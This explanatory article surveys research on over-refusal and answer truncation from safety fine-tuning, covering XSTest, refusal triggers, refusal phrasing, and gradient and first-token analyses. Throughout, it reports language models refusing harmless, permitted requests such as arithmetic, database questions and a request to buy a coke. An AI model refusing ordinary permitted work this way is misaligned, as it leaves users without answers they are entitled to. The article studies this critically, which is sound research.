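# Over-refusal and answer truncation caused by safety fine-tuning of language models

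## Safety fine-tuning and the ways a valid answer can go missing

Safety fine-tuning is further training that uses examples or rewards to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers normally do this before releasing a model. The training also affects harmless requests. The model refuses some of them, which researchers call over-refusal. For others, its reply or reasoning ends before it reaches a valid answer, which is answer truncation. The model may also score lower on science and mathematics exams unrelated to safety, a loss of accuracy called the safety tax.

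In a much-repeated case of over-refusal, Meta's Llama 2 model declined to say where to buy a can of coke, on the ground that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023, *XSTest*). More recently, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Frequent refusals did not reliably make models safe, since the model with the highest rate still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of the harmful prompts.

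### How a chat model is made

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Pre-training sets those probabilities. Developers feed the model a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and online books, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. A model at this stage has learned a lot of chemistry, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions. It may follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. Instruction training teaches it to answer, using example requests paired with good replies.

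The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is imitation. Developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and train the model to reproduce the refusals. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each refusal, and that sum has no term for why the request should be refused.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. Developers can train a separate model to score the better reply higher, or adjust the chat model directly so that the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike a set of example refusals, these pairs can show that a refusal was needless, because an annotator can mark it as the worse reply.

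In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. When the scorer has learned from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model judges replies against a list of written principles. If the safety stage rewards only harmlessness, a complete solution to a chemistry problem scores no higher than a polite refusal.

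Many recent systems are reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. They differ from ordinary chat models in their training, but Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the two have much the same internal structure. They write a reasoning model's output as a pair, T for the reasoning and A for the answer.

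A reasoning trace ends when the model produces a special marker token, whose probability training can raise or lower. When the marker appears affects the score. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *s1* by blocking the marker and inserting the word "Wait". When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry", their model was about to stop at two. Forced to continue, it rechecked the spelling and reached three. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the same method raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%.

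### The tests

To measure a safety tax, researchers give the model the same exam before and after safety fine-tuning. A handful of exams recur.

| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448 | one of four options | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four options | 25% |
| MMLU | 15,908 | one of four options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | one of up to ten options | about 11% |
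| MATH500 | 500 | written final answer | near 0% |
| AIME | 30 a year | written whole number, 0 to 999 | 0.1% |
| XSTest | 250 safe, 200 unsafe prompts | free text, judged for refusal | does not apply |

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside it got 34% after more than half an hour each with free use of the web. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Models have since outscored the experts. In December 2025 Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public implementation of the test, recorded 92.9% on Diamond for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, against a human expert baseline of 69.7%. Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a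 percentage point. Inspect Evals gives a statistical error of about three points for mid-range scores, so a fall of two or three points in a single run may be chance.

MMLU is broader and easier. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered its questions from practice exams in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed the trivial and faulty questions, added harder ones and increased the number of answer options, so that 83% of the questions have ten.

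The mathematics tests require a written result. MATH500 is a sample of competition problems. AIME is a three-hour, 15-question examination that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for strong American school students. Researchers usually combine a year's two papers, but each problem is still worth more than three percentage points.

Guessing raises the multiple-choice scores. If a model can answer a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a model that can answer 20% of the questions scores 40%. Real models do better than random guessing because they can rule options out. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made ruling options out harder by pooling the options of five GPQA questions into one list. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with step-by-step thinking off or minimal, fell from 88.7% to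 81.2%, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B fell from 51.1% to 37.6%.

Testers differ in how they score a non-answer, meaning any reply from which they can read no answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU, they took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not show up. For MMLU-Pro, Wang, Ma and colleagues search the reply for a letter and pick an option at random if they find none. Inspect Evals prompts the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. A model that refused every question would get about 11% on MMLU-Pro and zero on any GPQA run that counts a missing letter as wrong, while an MMLU score taken from the letter probabilities might not change.

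XSTest measures whether a model answers safe prompts, but not whether the answers are accurate. Its safe prompts, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden, contain words typical of harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues sorted the replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate.

### One chemistry question, five outcomes

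A harmless question on one of these exams might read, "A stove burns 12 grams of carbon with too little air, and all of the carbon turns into carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas. How many grams of carbon monoxide form? (A) 14, (B) 28, (C) 44 or (D) 56." Twelve grams of carbon is one mole, the standard unit chemists use to count atoms. Each carbon atom combines with one oxygen atom, so the reaction produces one mole of carbon monoxide, which weighs 28 grams, and the answer is B.

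The model may refuse outright, stating that it cannot help produce toxic gases. A person reading the reply would immediately recognize this as over-refusal.

The model may instead give a partial answer, in which it explains that carbon monoxide is dangerous, recommends a detector, and notes that the mass depends on the balanced equation, but never gives a figure. This reply seems cooperative but earns no mark. It differs from what Röttger and colleagues call partial refusal, which mixes refusing and complying. In one of their examples, the model first objected to "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time there, so the user did get an answer.

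A reasoning model may also stop reasoning before it reaches an answer. For example, its trace may establish that 12 grams of carbon is one mole and then end with the closing marker. The model may then output an apology, no answer letter, or a guess. A guess looks like any other answer letter, so scoring it does not reveal that the reasoning was incomplete.

The model can also give a complete solution that is wrong. If it assumes that the carbon burns to carbon dioxide, it gets 44 grams and chooses C.

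Training can cause all four of those outcomes. The last way a valid answer can go missing comes from outside the model. The tester or the service may have set a maximum length, and the reply stops in the middle of a calculation when it reaches that limit. This is a token-limit cut-off. Or a separate filter, a program that scans messages for dangerous content, may block a valid reply because it contains the words "poisonous gas".

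Length limits vary widely between tests. The MMLU-Pro runs in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) allowed 8,192 tokens per reply, whereas the AIME runs in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) allowed 128,000 for the question and reply together. As a last resort, the LFM2 scorer also accepts any letter followed by a punctuation mark or similar divider, so a trace that hits the limit while discussing option C could be scored as an answer of C. Training can contribute to truncation indirectly, since a model that has learned to write longer traces will hit a fixed limit more often.

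### Where the terms come from

The idea that making an AI system safe might reduce its ability is older than today's chatbots. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two years later, Askell and colleagues tested language models for this effect. They added 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant to the model's prompt and checked whether other skills suffered. Small models got worse at writing Python code, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got noticeably better. The result was encouraging but narrow, because none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might well reduce performance. *Training language models to follow instructions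 with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, then applied the term to performance lost through training and described RLHF as a low-tax method.

Tests for over-refusal followed in 2023 and 2024. On XSTest, Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Larger collections followed, including OR-Bench, the source of the harmless prompts in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, and OKTest, which has 300 safe questions containing harmful-sounding words. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) used both OKTest and XSTest but counted only full refusals, so its rates look lower than those that include partial refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses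 its title phrase for the reasoning accuracy that reasoning models lose after safety fine-tuning. The phrase was already in use with a broader meaning. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* lists it as a synonym for "alignment tax", which also covers extra computing power and developers' time.

### Suppressed or damaged

Safety fine-tuning may suppress valid answers or damage the model's ability to produce them, and an exam score cannot distinguish the two. If the answers are suppressed, the model leaves them out of its normal reply but can still produce them under some conditions, perhaps with a different prompt or a different opening to its reply. If the ability is damaged, no prompt brings them back. A light correction might restore suppressed answers, whereas a damaged ability has to be taught again.

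A refusal or a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model couldn't have answered correctly. A model may give a wrong answer when longer reasoning would have produced the right one, and it may refuse a question it would have gotten wrong. If a model normally gets 40% of GPQA questions right and now refuses ten typical ones, it has probably withheld about four correct answers and would have missed the other six.

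## How refusal examples teach a model to refuse harmless questions

Suppose a developer's safety data pairs a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office with the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Training on this pair makes the model more likely to refuse that request. But the request also mentions an office, a filing cabinet and documents, and it asks for an explanation of the steps. Nothing in the pair identifies stealing as the reason for the refusal, so training associates the refusal with all of these features. If no other example pairs a filing cabinet with a helpful answer, that association remains, and the model may refuse a user who has lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it.

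In a toy model, a request's refusal score is the sum of two weights, one for "steal" and one for "filing cabinet", each counted only when its term appears. Both weights start at zero. A training step on the burglary request, which contains both terms, raises the weights equally, say by 1, because they contribute equally to the score. The burglary request now scores 2, and a harmless request about a filing cabinet scores 1. Training on an example that pairs a filing cabinet with a helpful answer could return the cabinet's weight to zero without changing the weight for "steal". It would also lower the burglary request's score to 1, weakening protection against that request unless training raises the weight for "steal" further.

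In a real model, the overlap between two requests shows up in their gradients. A gradient lists how much a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of a reply. Write g(x) for the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal r to a request x. A small training step on a harmful request x, with step size η, changes the log-probability of refusing another request x′ by about

Δ log p(r | x′) ≈ η g(x′) · g(x).

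The dot product is large when the same parameters strongly affect the refusal of both requests, so refusals spread most to requests that the model processes in similar ways. These requests include pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless but contain words typical of harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for what is left of a harmful training request once the signs of harmful intent are removed. One example is a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Its harmless parts include creating a video, endorsing a product and the phrase "Can you help me".

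To isolate the triggers, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and write a harmless version that kept them. If GPT-4o then declined to answer the harmless version, they tried again. The burglary request became a question about retrieving documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o also rewrote each harmless request at three levels of change. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every object and action, level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number. The level 3 rewrite of the burglary Example dropped the cabinet and became a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

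They tested these requests on an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that complied with at least 80% of the prompts in each of three harmful sets. Before safety fine-tuning, it refused 3.6% of the clean requests. After training on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. At that setting, rewording alone (level 1) lowered refusals only to 70.6%, though the rewrites tend to keep key nouns such as "filing cabinet". Removing content lowered refusals further, to 64.3% at level 2 and 45.4% at level 3. A parallel experiment on Llama 2 is harder to interpret because that model's refusals already fell from 22.2% to 3.2% across the rewrites before any new training.

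Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of requests. A representation is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the text so far, and researchers can measure how closely two of these lists align. Among everyday requests, those that a safety-tuned Llama 2 refused had representations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This result is a correlation, and it comes from a model trained on refusals without any ordinary examples.

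The stronger evidence comes from the remedy that Xue and colleagues tested. Developers usually mix ordinary instructions into safety data to keep a model helpful. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with 248 harmless examples that they built from the triggers.

| What they measured in Llama 3 | Before safety fine-tuning | With about 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
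|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard pseudo-harmful prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but they led to more harmful answers, as the toy model would predict. The benefit depends on a close match, because refusals of everyday requests went back up to 54.6% and 60.3% when Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the level 2 and level 3 rewrites instead. Refusals did not fall below the original level on any harmless test in the table, although Xue and colleagues write that their method achieves this. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases,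 so an evasive reply without an apology would count as an answer.

### The apology and the reason

Changing the replies in safety data while keeping the same harmful requests also changes how much a model over-refuses. Most refusals in safety data begin with a refusal statement, followed by a rationale that explains the danger. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this form in 1,922 of the 2,163 replies in a public safety dataset and investigated which part causes over-refusal.

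Researchers fine-tuned four base models, which had been pre-trained but not instruction-trained, on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used a larger Llama model to rewrite the refusals in different formats by moving or deleting the statement of refusal, deleting the rationale, or changing how directly the rationale named the requested act. For a request about counterfeit money, the generic rationale is a condemnation of "this kind of behavior", while the specific one begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal".

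The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered. The last column gives the lowest and highest percentages answered across all four models and two sets of plainly harmful prompts, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Format of the 256 refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 | 0–3 |
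| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 | 2–4 |
| Statement alone | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 | 0–5 |
| Rationale alone | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 | 0–6 |
| Rationale alone, generic | 66 | 69 | 60 | 60 | 1–5 |
| Rationale alone, naming the act | 80 | 83 | 72 | 72 | 2–8 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 55 | 51 | 54 | 1–10 |
| Varied statements, then rationale | 55 | 63 | 44 | 43 | 2–10 |

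Moving the statement from the front to the end raised Llama's compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 60%. Deleting it raised compliance to 71%, and naming the act in the rationale raised it to 80%. Meta's chat version of the same model complied with 85%.

Safety fell slightly between the worst and best of those formats. Llama's compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2% to 4% on AdvBench and from 2% to 5% on MaliciousInstruct, and Mistral's rose from 0% to 8% on MaliciousInstruct. On four other prompt sets, which include some disguised harmful requests, the models trained on rationales alone complied about one percentage point less often on average than those trained on statements and rationales. Kim and Kim did not test the act-naming version on those sets.

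Apologies in refusal examples contribute to over-refusal partly because their wording is always the same. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale reduced Llama's compliance from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase doesn't express refusal. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model thanked them and recommended a plumber. The first words of a reply strongly influence the rest, so any opening that appears only in refusals can lead the model to reply cautiously. Replacing the usual refusal statements with fifteen different ones helped Llama and Mistral. On XSTest, it helped Qwen slightly and had no effect on Gemma.

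The rationales' greater length does not explain the gap. Rationales cut to one sentence were nearly as short as the statements, yet they gave Llama 74% compliance, against 48% for statements alone. The gap also appeared in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and in three base models that were given the examples only in their prompts, without fine-tuning. Increasing the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples widened the gap. Llama's compliance fell from 48% to 16% with statements alone, but only from 71% to 70% with rationales alone.

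These results call for caution partly because the scoring was strict. Kim and Kim had a language model judge the replies and told it to count any refusal or disclaimer as a refusal, even if help followed. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologized for having no body and then gave shooting tips, which was scored as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues would call that a partial refusal. For the Llama model trained on rationales alone, the strict judge rated 71% of XSTest replies as compliant, compared with 74% for human raters and 81% for a more lenient judge. Kim and Kim did not make this comparison for the models trained on statements, which are more likely to apologize and then help. Their large gaps may therefore overstate how often a user would have gone without an answer.

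Kim and Kim's MMLU results cannot show how much safety fine-tuning lowers scores, because all the models they tested had trained on the 256 safety examples. They report no score for a model trained on the 1,024 ordinary examples alone, which the comparison would need. Llama scored 52.3% after training on statements and rationales and 46.5% after training on rationales alone, while Mistral scored 46.6% and 50.9%, respectively. Kim and Kim call the differences between formats negligible, which is fair for the averages over six tests but less so for some single tests. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen scored 81.9% with statements alone and 69.2% with rationales alone.

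Developers can also keep the refusal and put reasoning before it. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests, with a rationale before each refusal. Llama-2-70B's compliance with safe XSTest prompts rose from 64% without rationales to 96% with rationales written by GPT-4. Prompting existing chat models to reason before answering also helped, raising one Gemma model's compliance from 52% to 68%. When Kim and Kim added a similar prompt, "Let's think step by step", their Llama model with statement-first training improved only from 39% to 41%. Their models were trained on only 1,280 examples, perhaps too few to learn to use such a prompt, whereas the chat models that Si and colleagues prompted had been through full instruction training.

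### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the cause in the model's gradients and representations. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts rose together during training. They then used the gradients for the first token of the reply to estimate how strongly a training step on one kind of prompt would affect the other. The estimated effect was large from the start and hardly changed, so Lu and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired this link in pre-training. Their sample had only 25 prompts of each kind. Many of XSTest's unsafe prompts are also deliberate near-copies of its safe ones, which accounts for some of the similarity.

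One proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 250 pseudo-harmful and 500 harmful prompts to adjust the model's representations at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. Training pushes the representations of different kinds of prompts apart and pulls those of the same kind together. It involves no refusals. Ordinary safety fine-tuning follows, and because the representations of the two kinds of prompts now overlap less, refusal learned on harmful prompts should carry over less to pseudo-harmful ones.

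The 250 prompts came from XSTest, so OR-Bench is the fairer test. On OR-Bench, compliance with pseudo-harmful prompts rose from 34% to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% in Llama-3-8B. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94% in Qwen and from 93% to 91% in Llama. MMLU scores fell by one or two points, but Llama lost five points on ARC-Challenge and six on OpenBookQA, both science tests. Over-refusal fell when Lu and colleagues reduced the similarity without changing the safety data, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

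They also added the same 250 XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to the ordinary fine-tuning data. Compliance on OR-Bench rose to 53% in Qwen2.5-7B and did not change in Llama. This seems to conflict with the success of the 248 matched examples, but two differences between the experiments could explain it. Xue and colleagues built their examples from the harmful requests in the training set and used no other harmless data. The XSTest prompts had no such counterparts and made up about 1% of the mixture.

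Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why over-refusal survives even when the training data includes pseudo-harmful prompts with correct, helpful answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients of harmful examples closely resemble one another, so their effects add up. The gradients of pseudo-harmful examples are more scattered. For a pseudo-harmful prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A training step on harmful examples changes m by about

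Δm ≈ η ḡ · (g_refuse − g_help),

where ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples, and the other two terms are the gradients for refusing and for helping on the pseudo-harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues found that ḡ resembles the gradient for refusing more than the one for helping. The change in m is then positive, and every batch of harmful examples pushes the harmless prompt towards refusal.

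Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, takes each pseudo-harmful example's update and removes the part that lies along the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It also adds a contrastive term. With 500 training examples, 100 of them pseudo-harmful, GOAL raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on hard OR-Bench prompts from 26% to 77%. A retrained version of contrastive refinement reached 73%, and plain fine-tuning on the same examples reached 66%, so most of the gain came from the data. In Gemma-7B, however, plain fine-tuning lowered compliance from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. GOAL does not change the harmful examples' own gradients, so its success does not prove that the influence of those gradients causes over-refusal. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown it to be the sole cause.

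Those gradients may be so alike because refusals are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct in the replies of WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of three safety datasets by this measure, against 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. They also raised the share of safety data from zero to 100% and tracked the residual stream, the running total of numbers to which each layer of a model adds its output. As the share rose, a main direction of variation in the stream drifted away from its original position, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 63% to 97%.

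Those results are weak evidence. The model had only one billion parameters, and its refusal rate was 63% even with no safety data, so something else must have caused those refusals. Liu and colleagues also propose an extra training term that raised XSTest compliance from 51% to 86%. They describe the term as a penalty on variation that concentrates in a few directions, but their formula rewards that concentration, so the improvement cannot confirm their explanation.

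The three studies agree that over-refusal comes from how a model represents requests and from how refusal training acts on those representations. They disagree on how much safety training changes the representations. Lu and colleagues found a stable similarity that predates safety training, whereas Liu and colleagues report growing distortion. Chen and colleagues add that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts look separate at layer 13 but overlap increasingly in later layers. These findings could all be true, since gradients and representations are different measurements and the models were trained differently. The remedies provide the strongest evidence for the similarity account.

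### Refusals without a risky word

Kim and Kim attribute over-refusal to "superficial cues", which is probably right for many XSTest prompts. They blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. In the Llama model with statement-first training, the most influential word was a risky one, such as "kill", in 48 of 79 prompts, and one that carried the request's meaning in only 7. When the model was trained on rationales alone, the most influential word carried the request's meaning in 78.

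To plant a cue, they also added the refusal statement, in otherwise identical data, only to replies whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word and stayed at 88% or above when it was another. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because most of the drop occurred whichever word was chosen. Compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word and to 42% with each of the other four.

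This explanation fits other cases poorly. Lu and colleagues tracked how likely Qwen2.5-1.5B was, during training, to answer a request to describe how a hurricane forms with one of a list of refusal openings. The total probability of these openings reached about 10% in the early and middle phases, although nothing in the request resembles a harmful one. Some openings on the list contain others, which inflates the total but does not explain the rise.

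Xue and colleagues found that their matched examples reduced refusals more on mathematics and database questions than on everyday requests. They attribute this to words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are risky in one setting and routine in another, because they think a model can easily learn to tell the two uses apart. That may hold for database questions, but school arithmetic problems don't use such words, and Llama 3 refused 95.8% of them after training with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues did not test another possible explanation, that the model may have learned to refuse based on some broad difference between the harmful requests and Alpaca, such as length or format, and that arithmetic problems resembled the harmful requests in that respect. Matched examples would remove that difference, which would explain why they cut the refusals to 1.0% without teaching any arithmetic.

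Their reinforcement learning runs suggest that blanket refusal and refusal of pseudo-harmful prompts have partly separate causes. In those runs, a rule scored replies from the same Llama 3 model for harm, and a penalty kept the model close to its original version. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused no arithmetic problems and 2.1% of database questions, but still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. It could be refusing the OR-Bench prompts because they resemble harmful requests, while refusal of arithmetic problems seems to depend on imitating refusal examples.

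The Llama 3 model trained by imitation with Alpaca refused about 96% of GSM8K questions. If none of those refusals contained an answer, it could have scored at most about 4%, however good its arithmetic was. Xue and colleagues counted refusals, not correct answers, so their results do not show how much of its arithmetic ability the model kept.

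## How the first words of a reply decide whether an answer follows

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the probability of a complete reply y to a request x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

An early token affects the probability of every token after it. Suppose a tuned model begins its reply to the carbon monoxide question with "I cannot" 30% of the time and with a step of the calculation 70% of the time, and that it goes on to refuse after 98% of the "I cannot" openings and 1% of the others. It then refuses 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 30%, of the time. If training raised the chance of "I cannot" to 60%, refusals would rise to about 59%, even if the model's predictions after each opening stayed the same.

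The 98% is invented, but a high figure is plausible, because text that starts with an apology seldom goes on to help, and models learn this pattern in pre-training. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two base models. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama-2-7B's replies harmful. When the researchers began each reply with "I cannot", the share fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively. Every request was harmful, so the experiment does not show how often a base model would continue such a refusal after a harmless question.

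Chat models rely on a handful of these openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies to the same requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 800 harmful queries. The model refused 480 of them, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens.

### Refusal before chat training and before the first word

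Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even when nobody supplies the first words of the reply. Their pre-training text contains many examples of people declining to do things, and for recent models it probably also includes some replies from earlier chatbots. Safety fine-tuning can therefore make an existing kind of reply more common instead of teaching refusal from scratch, which may be why a few hundred examples are enough to change a model's behavior so much.

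Signs of refusal also appear in a model's internal activity before the reply starts. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on a single topic. One prompt in each set asked about something the model could not know, such as a fictional person, and another broke a safety rule. Each of these had a near-identical twin that the model should answer. The researchers recorded the representations of six chat models at the last token of the prompt. A simple classifier used these representations to tell the safety refusals from their twins with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

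A classifier trained on safety refusals also recognized "I don't know" refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on "I don't know" refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared process first commits the model to refusing and that later layers specify the reason. They kept only the prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so their results don't cover the borderline prompts on which models over-refuse.

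The overlap may affect ordinary accuracy. General ability and factual accuracy fell substantially when Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals first and "I don't know" refusals second, but training in the reverse order preserved both.

### The change at each position

To see where in a reply training has changed a model, researchers compare the next-token predictions of the tuned model and the original at each position. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For position t it is

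D_t = Σ_v p_tuned(v | x, y_<t) · log [ p_tuned(v | x, y_<t) / p_base(v | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the reply up to that point and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_t is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It is large when the tuned model favors tokens that the original model rarely chose.

In a simplified case with only two possible tokens, if training raises the probability of a refusal opening from 5% to 95%, the divergence is 2.65, using natural logarithms. If the probability of a later token rises from 90% to 92%, the divergence is about 0.002.

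Qi and colleagues (2025) computed D_t for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B against their chat versions. Both models in a pair must be given the same text, so the researchers used the 330 harmful requests, each with a reply that complied. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

If the same holds for harmless questions, a tuned model that starts to answer one will finish it with predictions close to the original model's. The loss would come almost entirely from replies that start as refusals. This is an extrapolation, because the comparison used only harmful requests. The comparison also covers all the chat training the two models received, of which safety was one part.

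Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, also found the largest divergence in roughly the first 10 tokens. They then froze the Llama 2 base model except for its final layer, which turns the internal representation into a score for each token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of harmful replies on one safety test fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat model's 23.0%. Changing how the model chose tokens was enough to match the chat model's refusals on the safety test, but matching its arithmetic required changes deeper in the model.

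In one of their examples, the opening led the model to the right method. Asked for the total price of several dozen pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new final layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by its quantity, but then made a mistake in the addition.

### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kinds of replies that appear in training. People who write sample refusals refuse from the start, so imitation data contains no replies that begin to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses at the start almost never produces a reply that begins by complying, so the scorer has almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

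This is puzzling because a sample refusal may run to hundreds of tokens, and training applies to all of them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation based on autoregressive consistency, its term for a model's tendency to continue a text the way it has begun. After "I cannot fulfill", a base model already predicts much of what follows, so it has little left to learn from the rest of the refusal.

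The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. In imitation training, each step pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A refusal opening with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token in the training replies a probability above 1 − ε. At those positions, the gradient of the predicted probabilities is then smaller than

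C · √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the raw scores. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. The proof covers both imitation and direct preference training, and it shows that the later predictions stay close to the original through many training steps, provided the steps are small enough.

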